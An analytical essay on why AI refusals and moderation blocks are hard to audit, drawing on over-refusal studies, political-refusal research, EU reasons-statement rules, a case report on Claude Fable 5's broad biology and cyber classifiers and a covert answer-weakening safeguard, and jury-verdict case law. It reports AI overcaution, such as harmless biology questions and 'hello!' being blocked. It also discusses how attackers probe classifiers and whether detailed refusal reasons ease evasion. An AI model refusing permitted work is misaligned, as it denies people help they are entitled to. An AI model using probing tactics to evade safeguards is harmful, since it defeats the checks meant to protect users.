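| Gemini on Google Cloud, blocked prompt | one of three codes | no |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, blocked answer | ratings per category | yes |
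| Microsoft's service | severity and a flag per category | yes |

OpenAI's moderation model is only advisory, and OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies. The scores therefore don't necessarily explain why a user's content was blocked.

A classifier can return a detailed result that doesn't show which text triggered it. In a forum thread titled *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a developer posted an error from Microsoft's service, which had blocked a question in Polish about capital links between companies that share a credit risk. The result marked the hate, self-harm and sexual content categories as safe and listed "jailbreak" as the reason for the block. The developer's program added retrieved documents to the question, so the trigger could have been in a document, the question or the program's instructions.

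### A block on a whole website

OpenAI also decides which websites its browsing tools may open. An adviser to an international publisher writes in Search Engine Journal that ChatGPT has failed to load the publisher's pages since May 2026. In the adviser's control tests, two competitors' sites loaded in the same session, and so did a page on another domain that used the publisher's own technology. Five addresses on the publisher's site stayed blocked for weeks, and the site's server logs showed no requests from ChatGPT. OpenAI's coding tool gave a "site-safety policy" as the reason.

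These tests are good evidence that the block is on OpenAI's side and applies to the domain. The article also calls the block a mistake, which the tests can't show. OpenAI's support staff wrote only that they would determine whether the block was expected. According to the article, there is no public way to find out the reason for the block or get a proper review, so the publisher doesn't know what it would have to change.

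### How single labels distort counts

A service that attaches one label to each block also produces misleading statistics. Suppose 100 messages trip a cyber rule and 60 trip a biology rule, and 40 of these trip both. The service has then blocked 120 different messages. The counts in its log depend on how it chooses the label:

| How the log assigns labels | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| all grounds | 100 | 60 |
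| cyber first | 100 | 20 |
| biology first | 60 | 60 |

If a log records just the cyber rule when a message trips both rules, it shows only a third of the biology cases. Its two totals also aren't comparable, because the cyber total of 100 includes every message that tripped the cyber rule, while the biology total of 20 includes only messages that would have got through without the biology rule.

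If engineers removed the cyber rule, they might expect 100 fewer blocks but would get only 60 fewer. The number of biology cases in the log would rise from 20 to 60, although neither the biology rule nor the traffic had changed. Someone who didn't know about the removal could mistake this for an increase in dangerous biology requests.

Measured error rates can also be inaccurate. Suppose the biology rule was wrong about 24 of the 60 messages it flagged, and 22 of those errors were in messages that also triggered the cyber rule. The rule's true error rate is 40%, but a reviewer who checks only the 20 messages labelled "biology" will find two errors, or 10%. This could affect Anthropic's billing, which depends on how many false positives the company measures in each category, but Anthropic doesn't describe how it measures them.

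An outsider can't correct the counts afterwards. If a log shows 100 cyber cases and 20 biology cases, and the auditor doesn't know how the service chooses labels, anywhere from 20 to 120 messages could have tripped the biology rule. A second column for additional grounds would solve the problem, provided the service runs every rule instead of stopping at the first match.

### Refused requests from cyber defenders

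*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examines how often models refuse requests from people who have a good reason to ask about attacks. Its 2,390 conversations come from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. These figures include vague answers and advice to consult a professional, which a pattern-matching program counted as refusals.

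The researchers compared requests with and without certain features:

| Feature | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| a word such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| a claim of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| the same claim, in requests with such a word | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Campbell and colleagues call the security words the dominant predictor of refusal, but the percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one. About 36 of those were refused, out of 291 refusals in total, so about seven in eight refusals must have had another cause. The 50% rate, which they describe as particularly striking, appears to rest on only about ten requests.

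The comparison also can't show whether the words, the tasks or both caused the refusals. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without security words as semantically equivalent, but they sorted different requests by keyword rather than comparing versions of the same request. Students who analyse malware probably write "payload" more often than students who read logs, and the models refused 34.3% of the malware requests and none of the log analysis ones.

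In a further analysis, the researchers trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the security words and the claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.827. The refusals evidently depended on much more than the listed words, but the summary mixes the request's topic, style and any apparent harm, so the analysis doesn't identify the reason for the refusals.

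The finding on authorisation is surprising, and the researchers suggest that models treat such claims as a trick. Students may also have been more likely to claim authorisation when their request sounded dangerous. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They describe this as rephrasing refused prompts. If they retested only those prompts, the rate could fall but never rise, so random variation alone would have lowered it. Retesting the same prompts unchanged would have shown how much of the drop came from chance.

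### Audits of moderation services

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by choosing the inputs themselves. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used four datasets to send more than five million queries to commercial moderation services from five companies: OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw.

The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many replies that argued against hate speech, too many slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed, and too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that used coded language without naming a group. Both errors are consistent with a classifier that treats a group's name as a sign of hate, which makes it more likely to block harmless text that names a group and to miss hateful text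 that doesn't. An audit of hateful posts alone would have found little of this, because the hate itself could also have explained why a post was flagged.

OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. The results may not apply to current versions, because providers change their models. OpenAI warns that policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration over time.

### Political refusals and harm refusals

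The reason for some refusals by models developed in China is also unclear. A model may decline to help organise a protest because of the risk of violence or because of a political restriction, and the refusal may look the same in either case.

A simple approach is to compare which topics different models refuse. In one comparison in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), all five models refused questions about self-harm and suicide, but only two refused questions about China's political system. Caution about harm alone would not explain that difference.

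The same study looked for a visible sign of political refusals in a version of DeepSeek-R1. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it sometimes ended its reasoning immediately and refused. This was much more common for some categories of refusal than for others. But when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 queries. An auditor could have mistaken the missing reasoning for the cause of the refusals, when it mostly accompanied them.

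*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and distinguished errors from fixed messages and from refusals that the model wrote itself. DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere. The refusal count included some answers in which a model said it didn't know the person, so not every refusal was censorship.

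Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models with a stronger design. They kept the requested activity the same and set it in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. The fictional setting is a useful control because it removes the political reason to refuse while keeping any danger in the activity itself.

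A second experiment varied whether the request would help people act together and whether it favoured the government. The Chinese models reacted more to collective action than to criticism, and often refused even peaceful mobilisation in support of the government, which a general tendency to refuse criticism wouldn't explain. They also refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could distinguish criticism from organising when asked.

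Comparisons between groups of models were less reliable, because the gap in political refusals between Chinese and American models depended on which models the researchers included. Liu and colleagues also point out that models from different countries differ in training data, architecture and other choices, so their results don't show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern.

### What logs cannot show

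Liu and colleagues could isolate the political ground because they wrote the requests themselves, whereas a log contains only the requests that people happened to send. A log from the example filter might contain 1,000 messages that name the nationality, 990 of which also contain a listed word because the senders work in security. The filter blocks all 990, but it blocks messages with a listed word and no nationality just as often, so an auditor could detect the nationality rule only from the other ten. If those ten also seek help with an attack, the auditor can't detect the rule from any of the messages.

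More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would still lack the necessary combination. Statistical adjustment can estimate the nationality's effect among clean messages only if the log contains such messages or the auditor assumes a rule for combining triggers.

People also react to the filter. Users who have learned that "exploit" triggers it may avoid the word, so the word becomes rare in the log even if the rule is strict. Users who give up leave no record of what they would have asked. Outsiders usually can't see each sender's account tier, earlier messages or route through the system, and any of these may differ between the groups they compare.

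Logs are better than experiments for measuring how often something happens. Experiments on invented messages can show that mentioning a nationality is enough to get a message blocked, but not how many real users this affects. An auditor could use a log to find suspicious patterns and then test them with edited copies of the logged messages.

### Europe's duty to state reasons

European law already requires reasons for one kind of block. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for users must give them a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their content. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must set out:

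- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory
- the facts behind the decision
- whether the company used automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can contest the decision

The Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons concerns content that a service hosts, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot's refusal to answer a question. The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions. Still, the Digital Services Act offers the largest test so far of what companies write when they must give reasons. Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

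*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, covered 439 million records from about four months and found that platforms had automated the vast majority of decisions. They also cite a contradiction at X, which reported only manual moderation in its submissions to the database but acknowledged automated tools in its transparency reports. The platforms describe their own decisions in these records, and outsiders can't check the descriptions against the posts because the database omits the posts' content for privacy reasons.

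The form for these statements encourages the masking described earlier. The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires exactly one main category and allows others. A separate required field records whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's terms. If both apply, the platform can choose "incompatible with terms" without ticking the optional box that marks the post as illegal too.

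*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) identifies overlap in the list of categories. One category is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", but nearly everything else a platform prohibits also violates its terms. A platform that removes a scam can therefore accurately choose either "scams" or the catch-all. The catch-all's optional keywords include nudity and age restrictions, which also overlap with other categories.

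To see how the categories fit platforms' rules, Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify passages from the terms of 31 services. The model assigned the catch-all category 1,330 times, or 21.4% of all assignments, often together with a specific category. But the one human annotator agreed with only about 30% of the model's assignments in a sample, so these counts are weak evidence, much weaker than the overlap in the official list.

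The paper also cites an estimate by Kaushal and colleagues that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms instead of a law. Since nearly every answer is the same, readers learn almost nothing from the required choice between law and contract. A statement can rely on the platform's terms and still name "scams" as its category, so the estimate is not the share of statements that used the catch-all category, although the paper sometimes treats the two as the same.

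Other research that Ranucci and colleagues review found that platforms seldom fill in the optional fields and often give formulaic free-text explanations. In one analysis, nearly half the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the required category. The legal standard is loose enough to allow this, because it requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" without defining how precise that is.

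Critics have proposed changes to the form. In *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), ITIF recommended that the Commission replace vague reasons such as "scope of platform service" and split "illegal or harmful speech" into two categories. The current list no longer includes "scope of platform service" but still combines illegal and harmful speech. Ranucci and colleagues recommend more required fields and different categories for different types of service. The most useful change for an auditor of overdetermined decisions would be to make platforms list every category that would have been enough on its own for the restriction.

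### Would detailed reasons help attackers?

Providers can argue for keeping reasons short because someone who wants help with an attack could change whatever a refusal notice identifies and try again. Anthropic charges for some refusals for a related reason, to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale". The argument is strongest for precise triggers. An attacker who learns that a certain word caused the block knows exactly what to replace, but learns much less from a broad label such as "cyber".

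But once a service names one reason for a block, naming the others helps an attacker only a little. Suppose a message has two reasons, each enough for a block, and the attacker can disguise each one on the first try. If the service names one reason at a time, the attacker needs three attempts instead of the two needed with a full list, because the second attempt is still blocked for the other reason. The extra attempt has some value to the provider, because repeated violations can lead to a suspension. But an honest user has to spend the same time on an extra attempt, and is more likely to give up.

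Attackers can also learn what triggers a refusal even when the system gives no reason for it. They can add suspicious words to harmless messages and see which ones are refused, as an auditor would. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can switch to models without safeguards, while refusals hinder defenders who rely on safety-trained models. This argument is weaker when the protected model is much more capable than the unprotected ones.

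Some companies already publish itemised results for hate, violence and sexual content, evidently accepting the risk that these results help people evade the classifier. Evasion in biology or cybersecurity could do far more damage, so a provider could give the full list of grounds in those areas only to people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI already check the identity and purpose of security professionals before they reduce blocking, so they could return detailed reasons to the same accounts and to independent auditors.

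## Case report on the blocked requests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within a day, users were posting examples of harmless questions the model had declined, with notices that gave little explanation. Outsiders ran a few tests at the time, and Anthropic later explained part of what had happened, so some of the early guesses about the cause can be checked.

### A launch with one hidden safeguard

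Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking. To make the model safe for general use, Anthropic added classifiers, which its launch post says covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus.

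The post did not mention a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it at length. The safeguard covered requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips, and would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or slightly retraining it.

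Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. The true share was probably lower, since organisations that train large models are likely to be heavy users.

According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic added the safeguard because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical barrier would avoid helping the developers most willing to break that rule.

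A hidden safeguard of this kind is much harder to audit than a block. A visible fallback shows up on the first request, but to detect a hidden safeguard, an auditor would have to compare the quality of answers to matched requests, because any single bad answer could be an ordinary mistake. If the safeguard cut the share of correct answers from 80% to 60%, the auditor would need about 82 prompts in each group to detect the difference reliably, by the usual sample-size formula.

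### The reversal

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Many critics objected most to the secrecy, because a user could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could give.

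Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did, and that API developers would get a reason for each refusal. The system card's changelog records the new behaviour under 11 June.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for initially hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with what it called very few false positives. If this is right, making a safeguard visible increases false refusals, and Anthropic did warn that users might see more of them. It gave no figures with the explanation,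 so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was.

The model was then unavailable for almost three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. During that period, the law required Anthropic to refuse service based on nationality, which a fairness standard would ordinarily forbid.

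### What users reported

The complaints from the first days covered very different requests. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a reporter who asked basic questions about cancer and got answers from the weaker model. In The Register, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare reported that the classifier fired on the first turn of nearly every session, including one in which the only user input was "hello!".

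Users could learn little from the notices about why a request was blocked. In the chat app, they read that safety measures had flagged the message for "cybersecurity or biology topics", without being told which. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a notice quoted in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* named no subject and referred to "something in this session", so the cause could have been an earlier message.

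More complaints followed when the model returned in July. NDTV Profit (2026) collected posts about blocked questions on mitochondria, open problems in cancer research and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. By then, users saw a notice that the safeguards were intentionally broad and might flag safe "coding, cybersecurity or biology work". This notice was more candid than the earlier one, but it now listed three possible subjects.

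### Four explanations for one screenshot

A screenshot of a blocked question about cancer is compatible with at least four explanations. The classifier may have reacted to the word, to something earlier in the conversation, or to the account and its settings. Or Anthropic may have set the threshold so low that almost any biology question would exceed it. Each explanation predicts a different result in a simple test:

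| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| the word | use "cancer" in a question about star signs, and ask about tumours without the word | fallback only for the star signs |
| the conversation | send the same message in a new conversation | fallback only in the old conversation |
| the account or settings | change the account, then separately remove any added tools | fallback stops after one of the changes |
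| a broad threshold | ask many ordinary biology questions without alarming words | fallback for most of them |

The explanations can also be true together. A threshold determines how much evidence a block needs, and a word or an earlier message can supply that evidence. An auditor who suspected two of them would therefore need to test them together in a crossed design.

Every test would also need repeating. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, then got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic may have changed the classifier in between, or the question may have been so close to the threshold that a small difference changed the result. Repeating the question ten times on the first day would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

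One small outside test came close to what was needed. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* sent 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, each in a separate session. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's classifier blocked 43:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
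| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The separate sessions rule out conversation history as a cause. The account and settings presumably stayed the same, so they can't explain why biology questions were blocked so much more than philosophy questions, although they could have raised every question's score a little. A list of alarming words is also an unlikely cause, because the blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases a mixture can have at equilibrium. The best remaining explanation is a broad threshold for biology and chemistry.

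The test's most striking claim, that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, is less certain. The classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided).

The evidence is thinner for cybersecurity. The Context (2026) reports that Matt Suiche, a security specialist, gave the example of a request for "secure code" causing a downgrade, and thought the trigger "seems to be keyword based". None of the exam questions on computer security triggered a block, though they presumably contained plenty of security vocabulary. This is evidence against a simple word list, but particular words could still trigger the classifier in requests to write or change code, which the test didn't include.

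Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Famulare saw "hello!" blocked in six consecutive sessions. Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring the fixed text that Claude Code sends before the user's message, including the system prompt and tool descriptions. A screenshot of the conversation wouldn't show this text. Neither a word in the message nor a broad biology threshold explains the block.

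The conclusion is plausible but incomplete. The exam test also used Claude Code, and none of its 45 questions on maths, philosophy and econometrics was blocked, so the program's standard text wasn't enough to cause a block there. Unless the classifier changed between the two tests, something particular to Famulare's setup probably contributed, perhaps an added tool or the account itself. An institute that models diseases may well have tools whose descriptions mention diseases, but neither report of the case confirms this. Sending "hello!" from the same account without the added tools would have been a good next step.

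Anthropic confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Questions containing the word "cancer" were therefore probably blocked because they were about biology, although some people had concluded that the word itself was the trigger.

### Whether competition is a proper ground

The dispute over frontier AI development was different because both sides largely agreed on what the safeguard did and disagreed about whether Anthropic should restrict such requests at all.

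Anthropic has defended the restriction by citing the risk of speeding up less careful developers, national security, and its terms of service, which it called standard for the industry. On national security, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the safeguards keep Claude from helping foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Because the rule is itself overdetermined, rebutting one ground does not rebut the others.

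Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai criticized the first justification. He argued that if the worry is the pace of AI development, the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Blocking only the others lets the frontier advance and widens the gap in power. Anthropic can answer this objection only if it is more careful than the developers it blocks, which its competitors would dispute.

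Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the secret version of the policy supported people who say AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, warned that the restriction would hold back scientists who need AI methods for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replied that the vast majority of coding and machine learning work was unaffected.

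By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a company may legitimately refuse to help build rivals to its best model, even if its motives are partly commercial. He still calls the original policy a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

The contract is Anthropic's strongest ground, but it fits the classifier imperfectly. The terms prohibit developing competing models, while the classifier must classify requests mostly by their content. An academic who studies training infrastructure may never build anything that competes with Claude, so blocking their work would be a false positive under the contract. The national security ground has the same problem, since most people who ask about AI chips don't work for an adversary. An auditor who accepts all of Anthropic's grounds should still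 ask how often the classifier flags people to whom none of them applies.

### What the category added

After the reversal, app users could see which model had answered, while API developers got a category for the refusal. The category is more useful for diagnosis. If Famulare's "hello!" had come back as "bio", the obvious place to look would have been tool descriptions that mention diseases, and if it had come back as "cyber", tools that run commands or scan code.

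The category doesn't show which part of the request triggered the block. For one category, requests for the model's internal reasoning, Anthropic tells developers that the wording can be in a system prompt or tool description and that they should check those too. The same check makes sense for the other categories. The category may also omit a second reason for the block, and it doesn't show whether the request resembled a real attack or merely fell within Anthropic's safety margin.

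Users of the apps have a cruder method, which is to edit the previous message and try again, as Anthropic's help page advises. This may get them an answer, but they usually change several things at once, so they still won't know what triggered the block.

Even the visible fallback was easy to overlook in automated work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Testers who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with answers that Opus 4.8 had written.

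### Later changes and published figures

Complaints from different months can have different causes, because Anthropic kept changing the classifiers. The July version included a new classifier trained to stop a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get around the cyber safeguards. Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. A coding request that worked in June could therefore be blocked in July.

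In the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its testing. If the tests used the same requests before and after, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

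Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's November documentation shows that this model also has safety classifiers and that the restriction on frontier AI development is still in place.

None of these announcements gives a false-positive rate. The launch figure of under 5% counts all sessions with a fallback, right or wrong, and averages over people who never ask about biology. In outside tests, fallback rates varied widely by subject. Artificial Analysis reported fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, Agents' Last Exam on about 35%, and Vals AI on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93% accuracy with fallback answers included and 56% when it counted refusals as failures. The classifiers must therefore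 have stopped at least 37% of those questions.

Anthropic most recently reported "low volumes of false positives" in three categories, including biology and frontier AI development, as of September. A poor classifier can still produce few false positives if the category is rare. At the launch estimate of 0.03% of traffic, a million requests would produce 300 frontier AI flags. If the classifier were wrong about half of them, it would produce only 150 false positives.

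### What user complaints can establish

A genuine screenshot of a harmless question with a block notice proves that the system wrongly refused at least once. Famulare's report proves somewhat more, because it gave the exact input, ruled out files and earlier messages, and described a block that recurred. Complaints this detailed can point an auditor to causes that a prepared list of test questions would miss, such as text that the user never typed.

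Complaints can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many similar questions went through without comment. They also come disproportionately from biologists and security researchers, who were more likely than other users to trigger the classifiers. People tend to post the blocks that look most absurd, and a user who thought a block was reasonable had little reason to share it, even if the classifier had reacted to the wrong thing.

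The hidden safeguard shows a further limit. The outcry began with a paragraph in the system card, not with a user who noticed weaker answers. Without that paragraph, the people affected would have had no notice to photograph and probably no reason to complain.

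## How courts treat verdicts that do not state their grounds

Courts have long reviewed decisions that came without reasons, as the blocks on Fable 5 often did. In an American criminal trial, the jury usually announces only "guilty" or "not guilty", even if the judge has told it that any one of several grounds is enough to convict. If one of those grounds later turns out to be invalid, an appeals court has to decide whether to uphold a conviction that may have rested on it.

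### Verdicts that may rest on an invalid ground

In *Stromberg v. California* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a supervisor at a children's summer camp who led a daily ceremony of raising a red flag. California made it a crime to display such a flag as a symbol of opposition to organised government, as an invitation to anarchistic action, or as an aid to seditious propaganda. The judge told the jury that any one of these three purposes was enough to convict, so the instruction had the same form as the example filter's rule, H ∨ K ∨ N. The jury convicted her without saying which purpose it had accepted.

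A California appeal court doubted that the first clause was constitutional, because it could cover peaceful political opposition, but upheld the conviction on the other two. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside because it found the first clause invalid and could not tell from the verdict whether the jury had relied on it. This was a real possibility, since the prosecutor had told the jury that it could convict on the first clause alone.

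The jury may have accepted all three purposes, in which case the conviction was overdetermined. Stromberg did not have to disprove this. The Court resolved the uncertainty in her favour, but it sent the case back for further proceedings rather than acquitting her.

*Yates v. United States* (1957) applied the same rule to a ground that was constitutional but legally flawed for another reason. A jury had convicted 14 Communist Party leaders of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government and to organise the party. The Court read "organise" to mean founding the party, which had happened by 1945, so the three-year time limit on that charge had expired before the 1951 indictment.

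The government replied that the jury had been required to find both aims, so it must have found the advocacy. That inference is sound when both findings are required. For example, if a filter blocks a message only when it detects both of two triggers, a block proves that it detected each one. But the Court found the instructions too unclear to show that the jury had understood it needed to find both aims. An auditor likewise has to establish how a classifier combines its triggers before drawing this inference.

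### Grounds that merely lack evidence

The older common-law rule was much more lenient, since a general verdict stood if any one of its grounds was good. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Griffin v. United States* (1991) kept that rule for cases where one ground is legally valid but lacks evidence. Prosecutors had charged Diane Griffin with a conspiracy that had two aims, obstructing the tax authorities and obstructing the drug enforcement agency. Expected testimony never came, and no evidence connected Griffin to the second aim. The judge still told the jury that it could convict on either aim, and it returned a general guilty verdict.

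The Court upheld the conviction because jurors are "well equipped to analyze the evidence", so they have probably ignored a ground that the evidence doesn't support. But if the judge offers them a ground that is contrary to law, they may well use it, because they generally can't tell that it is invalid.

The example filter's nationality rule is a flaw of the kind in *Stromberg*, because the filter will apply any rule it contains. *Griffin* would apply if one possible ground for the block were a proper rule that the message didn't break. Suppose a provider's policy bans hacking and weapons, and its classifier blocks message A, which asks how to get into a mail server. Under *Griffin*, a reviewer would presume that the classifier had not misclassified the message as a question about weapons.

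That presumption is safe for a filter that only matches words, but it needs evidence when applied to a trained classifier. Shieldstral, for example, flagged far more of the Bluesky posts than human annotators did. A reviewer of such a classifier should know how often it finds each ground in messages that lack it.

The traditional rule was stricter in civil cases. *Toward a Uniform Rule*, a comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, points out the odd result that courts could overturn a civil verdict because one of 31 theories lacked evidence, yet uphold a criminal conviction even though the judge had misstated the law on one of two theories. Courts have since moved the two rules closer together. The comment proposes that in both kinds of case, courts should reverse for an error of law unless it was harmless, and uphold a verdict with an unsupported ground unless that ground did some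 harm.

### When an error is harmless

In *Hedgpeth v. Pulido* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how a court should judge the harm from a faulty jury instruction. A California jury had convicted Michael Pulido of felony murder, a killing in the course of another serious crime, after someone robbed a petrol station and fatally shot the attendant. Pulido said his uncle was responsible and he himself had only helped with the stolen cash register afterwards. The instructions wrongly allowed the jury to convict him even if he had joined the robbery after the killing.

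A federal appeals court held that the conviction had to be overturned unless it was "absolutely certain" that the jury had relied on a valid ground. The Supreme Court held that federal courts reviewing state convictions after the ordinary appeals should instead ask whether the error had a "substantial and injurious effect or influence" on the verdict.

When a decision is overdetermined, "harmless" can mean two things. It can mean that the result would have been the same without the improper ground, which is true of message A. It can also mean that the improper ground had no real influence, which is doubtful for message A, because the nationality rule matched and was enough by itself to block the message. Justice Stevens's dissent in *Pulido* supports the second, stricter reading. Drawing on an earlier case, he wrote that a court must ask whether the error itself had substantial influence,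 even if there was enough to support the result apart from the error.

The order of a system's layers can settle whether a rule was harmless. If an input classifier blocked message A because of the attack before any component checked the nationality, the nationality rule was harmless in both senses.

The case also shows how an itemised finding can go wrong. The jury had separately found that the murder took place during the robbery, and the California Supreme Court took this as proof that the jury had rejected the invalid theory. But a typographical error had put an "or" into the instruction for that finding, so the jury could also make it if the killing served to help the robbers escape, which would be true even if Pulido had joined late. Like a general verdict, a finding that contains an "or" does not show which alternative the jury accepted. Moderation labels such as "illegal or harmful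 speech" have the same defect.

### Agencies and their stated reasons

Government agencies, unlike juries, usually explain their decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned managers of a utility holding company who had bought preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders, because it believed courts had established principles of fairness that ruled this out.

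The Court found that these principles didn't forbid the purchases. The Commission then argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order, but it had not based the order on that experience. The Court held that it must judge an agency's order by the grounds the agency acted on, so it sent the case back.

The Commission reached the same result, this time basing it on its experience and the statute's standards. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order. The Court added that an agency must state its basis clearly, because a court should not have "to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action".

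This rule is stricter than the one for other decisions. As Stack (2007) explains in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, courts regularly uphold statutes for reasons that Congress didn't give, and an appeal court may affirm a lower court's judgment even if the lower court's reason was wrong. Sending a case back just so the lower court could give better reasons would waste time. But the law assigns some policy choices to an agency alone, so a court can't make them for it.

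Under the *Chenery* rule, whether the block on message A is upheld depends on the reason given in the notice. A reviewer overturns the block if the reason is "for naming a nationality", even though the message sought help with an attack. If the reason is "for seeking help with an attack", the reviewer upholds the block without considering the nationality rule. When the notice contains only the word "blocked", the reviewer sends the decision back to the provider for a reason. The rule protects people from reasons invented on appeal, but it is a poor way to find hidden grounds, since the stated reason can be acceptable yet incomplete or false.

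### Decisions with mixed motives

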